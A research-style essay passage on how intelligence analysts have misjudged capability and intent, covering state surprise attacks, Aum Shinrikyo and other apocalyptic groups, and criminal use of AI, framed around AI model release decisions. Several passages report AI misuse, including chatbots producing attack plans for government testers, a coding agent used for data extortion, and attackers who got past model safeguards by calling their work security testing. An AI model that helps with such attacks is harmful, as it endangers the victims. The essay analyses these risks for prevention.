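In 1973, Israeli military intelligence believed that Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel. This belief had been fairly accurate, but President Anwar Sadat had since decided on a more limited war. Egyptian and Syrian troops massed at the borders, and Soviet advisers' families hurriedly left both countries. Israeli analysts explained the Egyptian movements as an exercise and rated war as unlikely almost until the attack on 6 October. The war killed more than 2,500 Israeli soldiers. The analysts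 had rightly doubted a similar alarm that spring, which probably made them more confident in the autumn.

American and British officials did much better over Ukraine. From late 2021 they warned that Russia was preparing a large invasion, which began on 24 February 2022. French and German officials had doubted it. France's top general later said his country's analysts had thought that conquering Ukraine would be too damaging for Russia, and that Russia had other options. Like the American analysts in the Cuban case, they assumed that the other side would judge the drawbacks the same way they did.

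According to Bick and Potter (2026), in *Recalibrating U.S. Intelligence Strategy for an Uncertain Global Order*, the United States did not conclude that Russia would invade Ukraine until it had specific intelligence on Russia's plans. Vladimir Putin's 2021 essay on the unity of Russians and Ukrainians had worried American analysts but had not convinced them that an invasion was imminent. They had also failed to foresee Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 and its direct intervention in Syria in 2015. Bick and Potter argue that in those two cases American officials relied too much on precedent and underestimated Putin's willingness to take risks.

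Bick and Potter want analysts to take leaders' public statements more seriously as evidence of long-term aims, though not of timing. Putin described his aims for Ukraine for years, but days before invading he told the German chancellor that he would pull troops back. The advice is plausible, but its main examples are leaders who acted on what they said. North Korean officials have been threatening since 1994 to turn Seoul into a "sea of fire" and have never done it. To find out how reliable such statements are as evidence of intent, someone would also have to count the empty threats.

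### September 11, Bali, London and October 7

Vandepeer examines official inquiries into three terrorist attacks. The congressional inquiry into the attacks of September 11, 2001 found that American agencies had repeatedly warned that al-Qaeda had both the capability and the intention to attack Americans. But the agencies expected an attack overseas, and they had not linked sixteen of the nineteen hijackers to al-Qaeda.

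Before the Bali bombings of October 2002, which killed 202 people, Australian agencies had likewise warned that terrorists in Indonesia could and would attack Western interests. But only a month before the attack, Australia's defence intelligence agency had noted that Jemaah Islamiyah's past attacks followed a pattern of Southeast Asian rather than Western targets, a pattern the group broke in Bali. An Australian Senate committee concluded that the agencies should have assessed Bali specifically, because so many Westerners gathered in its hotels and nightclubs.

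The British case is the clearest test of a combined judgement about intent and capability. On 26 May 2005, the government's Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre lowered the national threat level from "severe general" to "substantial". Its summary stated that no group then had "both the current intent AND the capability" for an attack on the UK. Six weeks later, four British men killed 52 people on trains and a bus in London. A second group tried to do the same two weeks later.

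Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee (2006) published the full summary, which was more cautious than that sentence suggests. The analysts also wrote that the threat remained high and that an attack "might well be mounted without warning". In the longer report they acknowledged that there might be attack plans they did not know about. The committee judged the decision "not unreasonable" and thought it had probably made no difference on the day, because the separate threat level for land transport had not changed.

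The quoted sentence was still wrong. The analysts had no intelligence of a group ready to attack, but they wrote that no such group existed. They also overestimated how much the arrests of 2004 had weakened terrorists, as the head of MI5 later admitted. The official definition of "substantial" required both intent and capability, so the analysts had chosen a higher level than their own finding supported. They kept the level there because they saw a lot of worrying activity that they could not connect to a plot.

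MI5 had come across two of the London bombers as peripheral figures in other investigations but had not identified them as planning an attack. Two of the bombers had also visited Pakistan. But UK residents made almost 400,000 visits there in 2004, staying 41 days on average, so a long trip was very weak evidence that someone was planning an attack.

Israel knew far more about Hamas before October 7, 2023. Hamas governed Gaza, and Israeli intelligence had watched it for decades. Many Israeli officials believed that earlier fighting had deterred Hamas from a major war and that it wanted to keep the economic benefits of relative calm. According to The New York Times, Israeli officials had obtained a detailed plan for a similar attack more than a year beforehand, but considered it too ambitious for Hamas. When an analyst warned in July 2023 that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan, a senior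 officer dismissed the concern. In the October attack, Hamas and its allies killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. The Israeli military's investigation, published in 2025, found that the military had misjudged both what Hamas wanted and what Hamas could do.

The two mistakes reinforced each other. Officials who think a group doesn't want a war may dismiss its plans as fantasy, and then they have less reason to ask whether the group intends to carry them out.

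### Thousands of ordinary forecasts

Case histories can explain how analysts go wrong but not how often. The best evidence on frequency comes from *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, in which Mandel and Barnes (2014) compared 1,514 forecasts, taken from about six years of reports by a Canadian government assessment unit, with what happened.

They measured discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, because the forecast is the same on wet and dry days.

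The Canadian analysts did very well on both measures. In most of their forecasts, they gave events that happened a probability above 50% and events that didn't a probability below 50%. Mandel and Barnes wrote in the magazine Policy Options that about 75% of the events given a 75% chance happened. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from events that wouldn't.

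The main fault was underconfidence. An underconfident analyst might say 75% about events that happen 90% of the time. The problem was worse for harder forecasts, but Mandel and Barnes could reduce it by adjusting the probabilities afterwards. In the British summary of May 2005, analysts made almost the opposite error by expressing too much certainty.

A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, covered 3,622 forecasts. Of these, 2,013 used phrases such as "likely" that the researchers could convert into numbers, and this group again showed very good discrimination and calibration. The results did not support the idea that the analysts were accurate mainly because their topics were easy. But policymakers also have to read the other forecasts, more than two-fifths of the total, which were left out of that calculation.

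Some evidence also goes against the common picture of analysts who see only what they expect. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* cites experiments that found little confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, among British analysts. But analysts in an experiment have no earlier forecasts to defend, so the results may not apply to Israeli intelligence in 1973. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, add that agencies have rarely tested their own rules for good analysis, and that some might make the analysis worse.

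### From states to unknown groups

The Canadian results probably apply to forecasts about a known government whose leaders speak in public and whose army is visible, but they apply much less well to unknown small groups. Scoring written forecasts can't account for questions nobody thought to ask. For example, no analyst could have written a forecast about the four London bombers as a group, because nobody had identified the group.

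A second problem is that when an event is rare, most warnings of it can be false even if the method is accurate. Suppose a screening method catches 90% of people who are planning an attack and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. In a population of 100,000 that includes 20 people planning attacks, it flags 18 of them along with about 1,000 innocent people, so fewer than one in fifty of those flagged is planning an attack. If the same method is applied to 30 international crises, ten of which will end in war, it flags nine of the ten and usually none of the others. Nearly all of its warnings about crises are right, although its error rates are the same, because war is much more common among these crises than attack planning is among the population.

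An AI developer trying to estimate the intent of people who might download a model is much closer to the first situation, usually without any surveillance or informers. The developer might still be able to estimate how many attackers there are in a large population, as Righetti did, without identifying them. That task is easier, and it is the one a release decision requires.

### Errors about capability

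Analysts have made large mistakes about capability too. In the late 1950s, American analysts thought the Soviet Union might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s, and politicians warned of a "missile gap". After satellites photographed much of the country, analysts estimated in September 1961 that it had only 10 to 25 launchers. The earlier figures partly reflected a guess about intent, because analysts had assumed the Soviet Union would build missiles about as fast as it could.

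In October 2002, American agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear weapons programme. Charles Duelfer, who led the later part of the search, concluded that Saddam Hussein had wanted to be able to restart his weapons programmes once sanctions ended. The agencies were therefore more accurate about his intent than about his capability. They had also relied on his record of hiding weapons, so they took a lack of evidence as a sign of more concealment.

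Analysts have underestimated capability as well. For years, Western governments failed to grasp the scale of the secret Soviet biological weapons programme. Bick and Potter cite the Chinese AI model DeepSeek-R1, whose performance surprised observers in January 2025. They argue that as competitors become nearly equal, small changes in money, talent or supplies can produce breakthroughs that go unnoticed by agencies focused on governments.

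Analysts can judge intent correctly and still misjudge capability. The American officials who predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine also thought that Kyiv might fall within days, but Russian troops never took the city.

The rule of planning against capabilities rests partly on the claim that capability can be measured more reliably than intent, and these cases weaken that claim. Capability does have the one advantage that better instruments can sometimes settle a dispute about it, as satellites did in 1961, whereas no satellite could have shown Sadat's decision to fight a limited war.

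Vandepeer doubts the common advice to concentrate on whichever of capability and intent is easier to assess, because with small groups both may be nearly invisible until the attack. He notes that the London bombers made their devices from materials on general sale and spent less than £8,000, apparently from wages, loans and credit cards.

### Failures are easier to remember

Surprise attacks lead to public inquiries, while correct judgements that nothing will happen usually go unnoticed. For example, people still study how police missed signs about the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo before its sarin attack, but few study the many odd religious groups that police rightly ignored.

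A correct warning may also look false if it prevents the event. In early 2022, American and British officials published intelligence about Russia's plans partly to discourage an invasion. If Putin had called it off, the French and German doubters would have appeared right. Arrests that prevent an attack cause less confusion, because a trial can establish what the suspects intended, as it did after Operation Crevice.

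Nobody can fully check a recent American judgement of Iran's intent. In March 2025 the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, told the Senate that American agencies believed Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader had not authorised one. Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium worried almost everyone, so much of the argument was about intent. Donald Trump rejected the assessment in June, and Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that month. The attacks changed Iran's options and perhaps its aims, so its later behaviour can't show what it would otherwise have done.

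Case selection also weakens Vandepeer's critique of the capability–intent model. He points out that analysts in three countries used the model and were each surprised by an attack. But he chose successful attacks, so some kind of failure was almost guaranteed. He does discuss foiled plots in which investigators established intent in time. To show that the model performs badly, he would need to compare its results with another method's across attacks, foiled plots and false alarms.

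### Vandepeer's alternatives

Vandepeer's more convincing objection is that an analyst can score a group's capability and intent only after discovering that the group exists. He proposes supplementing the model with three approaches that don't require a named attacker.

The first approach starts with vulnerability, meaning who or what an attacker could harm. Officials had identified the London Underground as a likely target before July 2005 without knowing about the bombers. The Australian committee's criticism over Bali used the same reasoning, since anyone could have found out where Western tourists gathered. But a modern country has an almost endless number of targets, and an analyst who ignores attackers has little basis for choosing among them.

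A second approach is to assess the environment, which Vandepeer defines by place, time and wider trends. Governments can make a country harder for terrorists to operate in without knowing who they are, for example by checking identity documents more carefully. Vandepeer cites Stewart Patrick's finding that international terrorists generally prefer weak but functioning states to collapsed ones, because they need banks, transport and communications. Such findings help a government decide where to look, but they don't show which people have decided to attack or when.

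In the situational approach, analysts study what leads people to become violent. Vandepeer draws on the psychologist Philip Zimbardo, who argued that people are more likely to do harm when they feel anonymous and when a group or authority gives them permission. Critics have challenged Zimbardo's best-known evidence, the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, partly because the staff coached the guards. The broader idea is still useful because it implies that people who have no harmful intent today can develop it.

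Before the London bombings, British analysts had considered how people become radicalised, but they wrongly thought that it took long indoctrination and was less likely in Britain than elsewhere. Vandepeer acknowledges their mistake. He presents his wider model as a direction for research and has not tested whether it would have produced better warnings than the capability–intent model or just more warnings.

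## What do tiers miss about apocalyptic and nihilistic attackers?

Analysts who can't identify attackers in advance can still study what usually stops attackers from killing more people. Most terrorist groups hold back because they want things that they would lose by committing a massacre. A few groups and individuals don't want those things, and capability tiers don't distinguish them from other attackers.

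### Why most groups limit killing

Terrorist groups need supporters. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists legitimacy and recruitment among their aims, and too much killing can damage both. In August 1998, a Real IRA car bomb killed 29 people in the Northern Irish town of Omagh, and public anger led the group to announce a ceasefire within weeks. In 1997, gunmen from Egypt's Islamic Group killed 62 people at Luxor, most of them tourists. The group lost much of its remaining support, and its leaders later renounced violence.

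Even al-Qaeda worried about losing public support. In 2005 its deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, warned the head of its Iraqi branch that ordinary Muslims would not accept his attacks on Shia civilians. The attacks continued, so this kind of pressure doesn't always prevent violence.

A group that holds territory also risks losing it, and most leaders want to stay alive. Al-Qaeda lost its bases in Afghanistan within about three months of September 11. Groups that hope to negotiate have another reason for restraint, because few governments could make a deal with people who had just poisoned a city. The Provisional IRA, whose political allies eventually joined peace talks, often telephoned warnings before its bombs went off.

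These restraints are practical rather than moral, and they can fail. Islamic State governed millions of people and still used chemical weapons in Iraq and Syria.

### Beliefs that remove the limits

Some groups expect to survive a catastrophe. In 1972 Chicago police arrested two college students who had founded a group called R.I.S.E. They planned to kill most of humanity with disease and repopulate the planet with a few chosen people, whom they would immunise first. A group like this doesn't need public support, but it must protect its own members, which is technically difficult in itself.

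Other groups want to cause the catastrophe. In the 1980s an armed Christian commune in Arkansas, the Covenant, the Sword, and the Arm of the Lord, stored cyanide to poison city water supplies, hoping to hasten the return of the Messiah. Some neo-Nazis, known as accelerationists, want to speed up the collapse of society so they can build a white state afterwards. Retaliation may not deter such people, because they may welcome a wider war.

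Other attackers are individuals who want destruction for its own sake and have no plan for what follows. They have no supporters to lose and no territory to defend, and many expect to die in the attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments restrain rival superpowers through deterrence but stop terrorists by limiting their access to AI capabilities. Limiting access makes sense for people who want to die, since there is little left to threaten them with.

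Beliefs also affect how much capability an attacker needs. A separatist movement has almost no use for a contagious disease, which would kill its own people. A group that expects to survive would need a way to protect itself as well as the disease, while someone who wants everyone dead needs only the disease. If all three have the same money and skill, they belong in the same tier, even though the third has the easiest task.

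### Aum Shinrikyo's aims

The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo is the best-documented case of an apocalyptic group with serious resources. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, opened a yoga school in Tokyo in 1984 and by 1995 had about 10,000 followers in Japan and more in Russia. At first he taught that his followers could prevent a nuclear Armageddon by spreading his teachings. Later he taught that the war was inevitable and that they had to prepare to survive it. Aum eventually moved towards causing a catastrophe, and OODA Loop, a security news site, describes the sect's scientists as hoping to hasten the doomsday Asahara foretold.

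In November 1989 Aum members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who was helping members' families, along with his wife and baby son. Asahara taught that killing people could rescue them from bad karma, a doctrine that removed most moral limits on whom his followers could kill. In February 1990 he and 24 followers stood for parliament, and all of them lost. According to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror*, electoral failure prompted the group to pursue more violent alternatives, and it set up its first weapons laboratory that year. Aum was already violent by then, so the election may have shifted its targets from critics to strangers.

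Aum Shinrikyo began with biological weapons. In 1990 they sprayed what they believed was botulinum toxin near American bases, the Imperial Palace and Japan's parliament, and nobody noticed. In 1993 they released anthrax over a Tokyo neighbourhood. Residents complained about the smell, but no one fell ill. Bleek concludes in *CNS Issue Brief* that repeated failures did not dissuade the group.

Aum had more success with chemical weapons. In June 1994 its members released the nerve agent sarin in Matsumoto, killing eight people, one of whom died in 2008 after 14 years in a coma. On 20 March 1995 they released sarin on the Tokyo underground. Zanders (2016), in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, gives the toll as 13 dead and more than 5,500 injured, and a fourteenth victim died in 2020.

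Both sarin attacks had ordinary aims. In Matsumoto the main targets were judges hearing a land dispute that involved Aum, and in Tokyo the leaders wanted to disrupt police raids they expected within days. Aum's apocalyptic beliefs explain why it built a plant to make sarin by the tonne and was willing to use the weapon, but fear of losing in court or going to prison better explains when it attacked. An analyst who looked only at Aum's ultimate goal would have missed this, and might have assumed that more police pressure would make the group less dangerous.

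### What the authorities knew

Japanese police had several warnings. An Aum badge turned up in Sakamoto's home after the family disappeared in 1989. After the Matsumoto attack, the police first suspected a local man whose wife was one of the victims. But by November 1994 they had found chemical traces of sarin production in soil near an Aum compound, and a newspaper reported the discovery on 1 January 1995. Asahara had much of the evidence destroyed, so his chemists had to make the Tokyo sarin in a hurry, and its impurity probably saved many lives.

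The police were slow to act partly because Aum was a registered religion, and Japanese law gave religions strong protection from state interference. By March the police were preparing to raid Aum's buildings, but Aum attacked two days before the raids.

US Senate investigators found later that year that American agencies had paid the group almost no attention, even though it had a New York office and Asahara was publicly predicting war with the United States. His preaching alone was weak evidence, since many religious leaders predict Armageddon and almost none build a chemical plant. It was much stronger evidence when combined with the murders and the sarin traces, but only the Japanese police knew about those for most of that time.

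Rating Aum by capability would have correctly placed it among well-resourced organisations. It would probably have scored at or near the top of Zhang's scales for money, organisation, infrastructure and time, but so would an ordinary chemical company.

### Cost and deaths

Aum also shows that an attacker's spending can be a poor predictor of how many people it will kill. The cost figures here are Zhang's, in 2026 dollars, and the death counts exclude the September 11 hijackers.

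| | Cost | People killed | Cost per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aum's sarin programme | $69 million | 22 | $3.1 million |
| September 11 attacks | $900,000 | 2,977 | $300 |

Aum spent about 77 times as much as the September 11 plotters and killed fewer than 1% as many people. Zhang's five-tier money scale would put Aum in the top tier and the September 11 plot in the middle tier, the opposite of their order by deaths.

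The comparison is somewhat unfair to Aum, because its figure covers a whole programme, including a large plant that never worked as planned, while the September 11 figure leaves out al-Qaeda's camps and salaries. The official commission on the attacks reported that al-Qaeda had been spending about $30 million a year, or roughly $55 million in 2026 dollars. Counting five years of that spending towards the attacks would still put the cost per death at about $92,000, far below Aum's.

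The choice of method clearly mattered more than the budget in these two cases, though two cases can't establish a general rule. Al-Qaeda's hijackers turned existing aircraft into weapons, whereas Aum tried to build an industry from scratch. Asahara was fascinated by unusual weapons, and his group might have killed more people with ordinary explosives. An attacker's preferences can therefore reduce the danger it poses as well as increase it.

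### Nihilistic violent extremists

In 2025 the FBI began using a new category in court filings, "nihilistic violent extremists". It defines them as people who commit crimes for political, social or religious goals that come mainly from "hatred of society at large and a desire to bring about its collapse". The definition is broad, and a little odd because someone with a political goal isn't strictly a nihilist. Much of the FBI's work in this area concerns 764, an online network whose members coerce children into hurting themselves. The bureau said in 2025 that it had more than 250 investigations linked to the network, but that number is a poor guide to how many people would want to cause an epidemic.

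The bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, on 17 May 2025 is closer to the kind of attack that worries AI developers. Guy Edward Bartkus, 25, set off a car bomb outside the clinic, killing himself and injuring four other people. He believed that it was wrong to bring people into the world without their consent, and he wanted life itself to end. The head of the FBI's local office described his beliefs as nihilistic. Bartkus had a reason for choosing his target, but the attack served no cause that could have gained from restraint.

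Court papers against an alleged accomplice, Daniel Park, describe records from an AI chat application in which Bartkus asked how to make powerful explosions. According to prosecutors, Park sent him a large quantity of explosive material and stayed at his home for about two weeks. Park died in custody before trial. The papers don't show that Bartkus needed the AI system. He had experimented with explosives before, and he had human help.

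A company that hosts its own model can see signs of a user's intent. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account the previous June because of violent content, but had not told the police because it did not see a credible and imminent plan. Whatever the motive, the company had evidence of possible intent eight months before the attack.

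*Tell me how to make a bomb*, from the counterterrorism research centre ICCT, describes the arrest of a Montreal teenager in late August on suspicion of planning a school attack. Police alleged that he may have used AI in the planning and that an extremist ideology motivated him. Like Bartkus, he is not accused of seeking a biological or chemical weapon. A Breaking Defense opinion piece (2026) argues that AI companies should give conventional attacks about as much weight as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. These cases partly support that view, though an epidemic could kill far more people than a conventional attack.

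### Predictions about a first major attack

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2026, makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack using cyber, biological or chemical means may happen. It focuses on mistakes by developers, distributors and governments that could make an attack possible.

Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, explained some of the reasoning to Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*. A major event would cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, thresholds that also appear in some AI laws. Casper expects the attacker to have used either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards. That is plausible, but it covers most of the ways an attacker could get help. An attack that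 used a well-guarded closed model would count against his prediction, although people might conclude afterwards that the safeguards must have been poor.

The Tokyo attack would easily have met the threshold for a major attack because of its injuries, while Palm Springs would have fallen far short of it. The threshold is useful for deciding whether a prediction came true, but an estimate of intent should also count small and failed attacks, because someone who tries to kill thousands and injures four is still evidence that such people exist.

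### Does capability still limit them?

The best argument for setting motive aside is that people who want mass destruction are rare and usually bad at it. The founders of R.I.S.E. never came close to their goal. Aum's biological weapons program failed despite having money, scientists and years to work, and Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, takes this as a sign that such weapons may be much harder to make than many people had alleged. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* adds that terrorists have usually preferred cheap and reliable tools, and that many of the predicted AI threats remain hypothetical. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones* that analysts see no capacity, even among organised jihadists, for another attack as sophisticated as September 11.

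The traits that remove restraint may also get in the way of technical work. A person who hates everyone will struggle to recruit a chemist, and a leader who believes he is divine may not hear that an experiment has failed.

GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, disputes the assumption that a lone attacker's capability will always lag behind intent. It compares such a person to a "vibe coder", who can't program but can now build an app by describing it to a model. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) recounts that the US Government Accountability Office reported on 18 November 2026 that four leading chatbots had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators prompted them. Juelich also interviewed former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram, who said they had begun using AI years ago. So at least one armed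 group has already used AI, though it is an established organisation rather than a band of isolated nihilists.

A viable plan is only one part of an attack. Suppose an attacker must complete five stages, from choosing a workable plan to carrying it out, and has a 30% chance of completing each one they reach. The chance of completing all five is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If a model raises the chance at one stage to 90%, the overall chance rises to about 0.73%, triple the original but still small. If it raises the chance at three stages to 90%, the overall chance rises to about 6.6%, 27 times the original. These numbers are invented, but they show why help with planning alone might change little, while help with most of the stages could change a great deal.

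### What uplift would have to supply

Aum's history suggests what kinds of help would matter most. *Aum Shinrikyo*, by Danzig, Sageman and Leighton (2011), examines how the sect developed its weapons. It draws on extensive interviews with members, some of them on death row, according to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. At the report's launch, Danzig said that a trained chemist could follow a recipe, but that growing bacteria took a "hands-on feel", according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011).

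A model would therefore have to supply some of the practical judgement that people normally pick up from working beside an expert. Some evidence suggests this is harder than answering questions. In a trial by the research group Active Site, 153 novices spent eight weeks on biology laboratory tasks. About 5% of those with AI models completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the trial used models from mid-2025, and current ones are far more capable.

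Aum also needed honest feedback, because its scientists did not know that their anthrax was harmless and kept releasing it. A model that could detect such a failure might have led them to fix the problem, or to give up on biology sooner and put more effort into sarin, so better advice would not necessarily have made them less dangerous overall.

A model could partly replace accomplices for a lone attacker. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that AI offers adaptable guidance without the security risk of involving other people. They judge that it will probably raise both the number of attempts and their success rate, while physical obstacles continue to limit how severe the attacks are. They don't estimate how large these changes will be. Accomplices can inform on a plot or talk its leader out of it, so replacing them with a model would also remove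 a restraint on the attacker.

But a model can't ship materials, which Bartkus allegedly relied on Park to do. Suppliers who check their customers could still stop an attacker who has excellent advice. To find out whether its model would help such people, a developer should give novices a harmless practical project that includes buying supplies, and see whether they notice their own mistakes and recover from them.

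## How does the profit motive shape what criminals do with AI?

Profit-seeking criminals, unlike apocalyptic attackers, need victims who survive and can pay. They also want low costs and little attention from the police. Most would therefore gain more from a tool that makes ordinary attacks cheaper than from one that makes a catastrophe possible. A gang can sell stolen data or demand a ransom for a company's files, but it has no obvious way to profit from an epidemic, which would also set off an enormous manhunt and might infect its own members.

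One exception was in 2017, when a man put poison in jars of baby food in German shops and demanded more than €10 million from retailers. Nobody died, and a court convicted him of attempted murder. An extortionist could threaten to release a pathogen in the same way, and might have to prove that the threat was real. But this would be a lot of work and danger for a single payment when there are thousands of companies with badly protected servers to attack instead.

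### Why cheaper attacks matter

Suppose each attack costs a gang $2,000 in time and tools, and 2% of attacks bring in $50,000. The average attack brings in $1,000, so the gang would lose money and has no reason to try. If AI cuts the cost to $200, the same attack makes a profit of $800 on average, and the gang now has a reason to attack every company it can reach. A trial that measured only success rates would find no uplift, because the chance of success hasn't changed.

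The number of attacks can matter more than their success rate. In the earlier invented comparison of states, small groups and criminals, 2,000 criminals each made one attack a year, and the release added 10 deaths by making those attacks more likely to succeed. If the release also tripled the number of attacks, it would add 90 deaths instead of 10, more than the 80 from groups set on mass killing.

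Criminals looking for easy victims also give up quickly, whereas someone determined to damage a particular hospital would keep trying. In February 2026 Amazon described a Russian-speaking attacker, either one person or a small group, who had used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries in about five weeks. The attacker mostly exploited weak passwords and moved on when a target was well defended.

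### The division of labour

Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Its developers often rent it to affiliates, who carry out the break-ins, while other criminals sell stolen passwords or launder the money. The ransomware group DarkSide took 25% of its affiliates' ransoms under $500,000 and 10% of those over $5 million. Affiliates don't need to know how to write the software, and its developers may know little about the victims.

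Fraud is also divided among different people. Some sell lists of phone numbers or copies of bank websites, others talk to the victims, and others move the money. In Southeast Asia, gangs have forced trafficked people to write to victims from guarded compounds. A language model can do much of that writing in any language, though somebody still has to collect the payments.

AI can also let one person do several of these jobs. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The criminal also used the tool to analyse victims' finances and set ransoms, which sometimes exceeded $500,000. An analyst who rated attackers by team size would have underrated this criminal.

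### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let a language model plan and carry out a break-in with little human help. Security professionals originally built such programs to test their own organisations' defences.

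The NCSC found that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. It still credited the frameworks with "an uplift in capability", because they work faster than people, search exhaustively and cost little to run. Both findings can be right, because capability includes time and money, and a beginner may now be able to afford a break-in that professionals could always carry out.

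The rise is very recent. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that on 3 November British officials were still warning of a surge to come, and that experts had not yet seen attacks increase in line with the number of newly discovered software flaws. Some of the increase may reflect investigators learning to recognise AI-assisted attacks.

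On 5 December, the FBI warned in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) that largely automated campaigns had targeted several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's new official term for AI.) The FBI announced no arrests and did not identify those responsible, according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026).

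Much of the warning concerns ARTEX, a free framework released in the summer. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that both criminals and states have used it, so reports of ARTEX attacks do not measure crime alone. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) does describe one campaign as financially motivated. The attackers targeted South Korean financial institutions and took personal information about roughly 67,000 people.

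Companies in Japan reported 830 cases of unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with 303 in all of September, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). The daily rate in October was about five times September's. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) adds that 588 of the October cases affected fewer than 100,000 people each, while four affected more than 10 million.

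AI's role in many of the Japanese cases is suspected but not established, and we can't tell from a data theft alone whether the thief wanted money or secrets. The figures also depend on when companies discover a breach, which may be long after it began, and one attack can produce many reports. On 13 November an attack on KARTE, a service that other businesses use, led to breaches affecting about 2,200 companies, according to Jiji Press's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). A private survey counted 52 breaches at such providers in November, up from fewer than ten a month until the summer. Attacking a shared supplier makes commercial sense because one break-in can yield thousands of victims.

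### How much money is involved?

The FBI's latest annual loss figures cover 2025, before the autumn surge. Victims reported losing $20.877 billion to online crime, 26% more than in 2024, and fraud accounted for 85% of the losses, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). For the first time, the FBI also counted complaints that mentioned AI. PPC Land's *AI linked fraud costs Americans 893 million FBI reports for 2025* reports 22,364 such complaints, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of all reported losses.

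Complaints to the FBI that mentioned AI involved an average loss of about $40,000, compared with about $21,000 for all complaints. This doesn't show that AI doubles what a fraudster earns, because about 70% of the AI-linked losses came from investment scams, according to figures in iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Across all investment scams, with or without AI, the average loss was about $118,000. The FBI thinks its AI figures may be too low, which is plausible because victims often can't tell whether a person or a model wrote to them.

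AI companies' own reports also mostly describe familiar crimes. OpenAI concluded in October 2025 that malicious users were using AI to speed up old methods and had not gained new kinds of attack from its models. It estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to run them. But these reports tend to come from companies that host their models and can see how people use them, so the public record probably understates criminal use of open models.

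### Open models or resold access?

The NCSC said the attackers' costs were low largely because they combined the frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API lets a customer's software send requests to a hosted model. A reseller might use stolen or fraudulently opened accounts, so the model's owner doesn't see who is using them.

In some cases the source of the model is known:

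| Case | Model | How criminals got it |
|---|---|---|
| Extortion of 17 organisations, 2025 | Claude | Direct use of a hosted service |
| Storm-2139, a network that sold tools for making abusive images | OpenAI models hosted by Microsoft | Resold access through stolen customer credentials |
| Two chatbots sold as "WormGPT" | Grok in one, Mixtral in the other | A hosted model in the first, an open-weight model in the second |
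| ARTEX attacks, 2026 | Mostly DeepSeek's Flash models | Unclear |

The ARTEX row is unclear because DeepSeek publishes weights and also sells cheap hosted access. According to the FBI, attackers favoured its Flash models because they balanced ability with low cost and showed no obvious safeguards when attackers presented the work as security testing. If the attackers used hosted access, they may not have needed to modify the weights.

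Criminals also misuse hosted models, but each account a host closes adds to their costs, and people working for profit are especially sensitive to costs.

### Does profit limit harm?

The usual evidence that the profit motive shapes what criminals do comes from the attack on Colonial Pipeline, a company that carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. In May 2021, DarkSide's ransomware infected the company's business computers, and the company shut the pipeline for several days as a precaution. Drivers queued for petrol and some stations ran out. DarkSide posted a statement saying "Our goal is to make money, and not creating problems for society" and promised to check its affiliates' targets in future.

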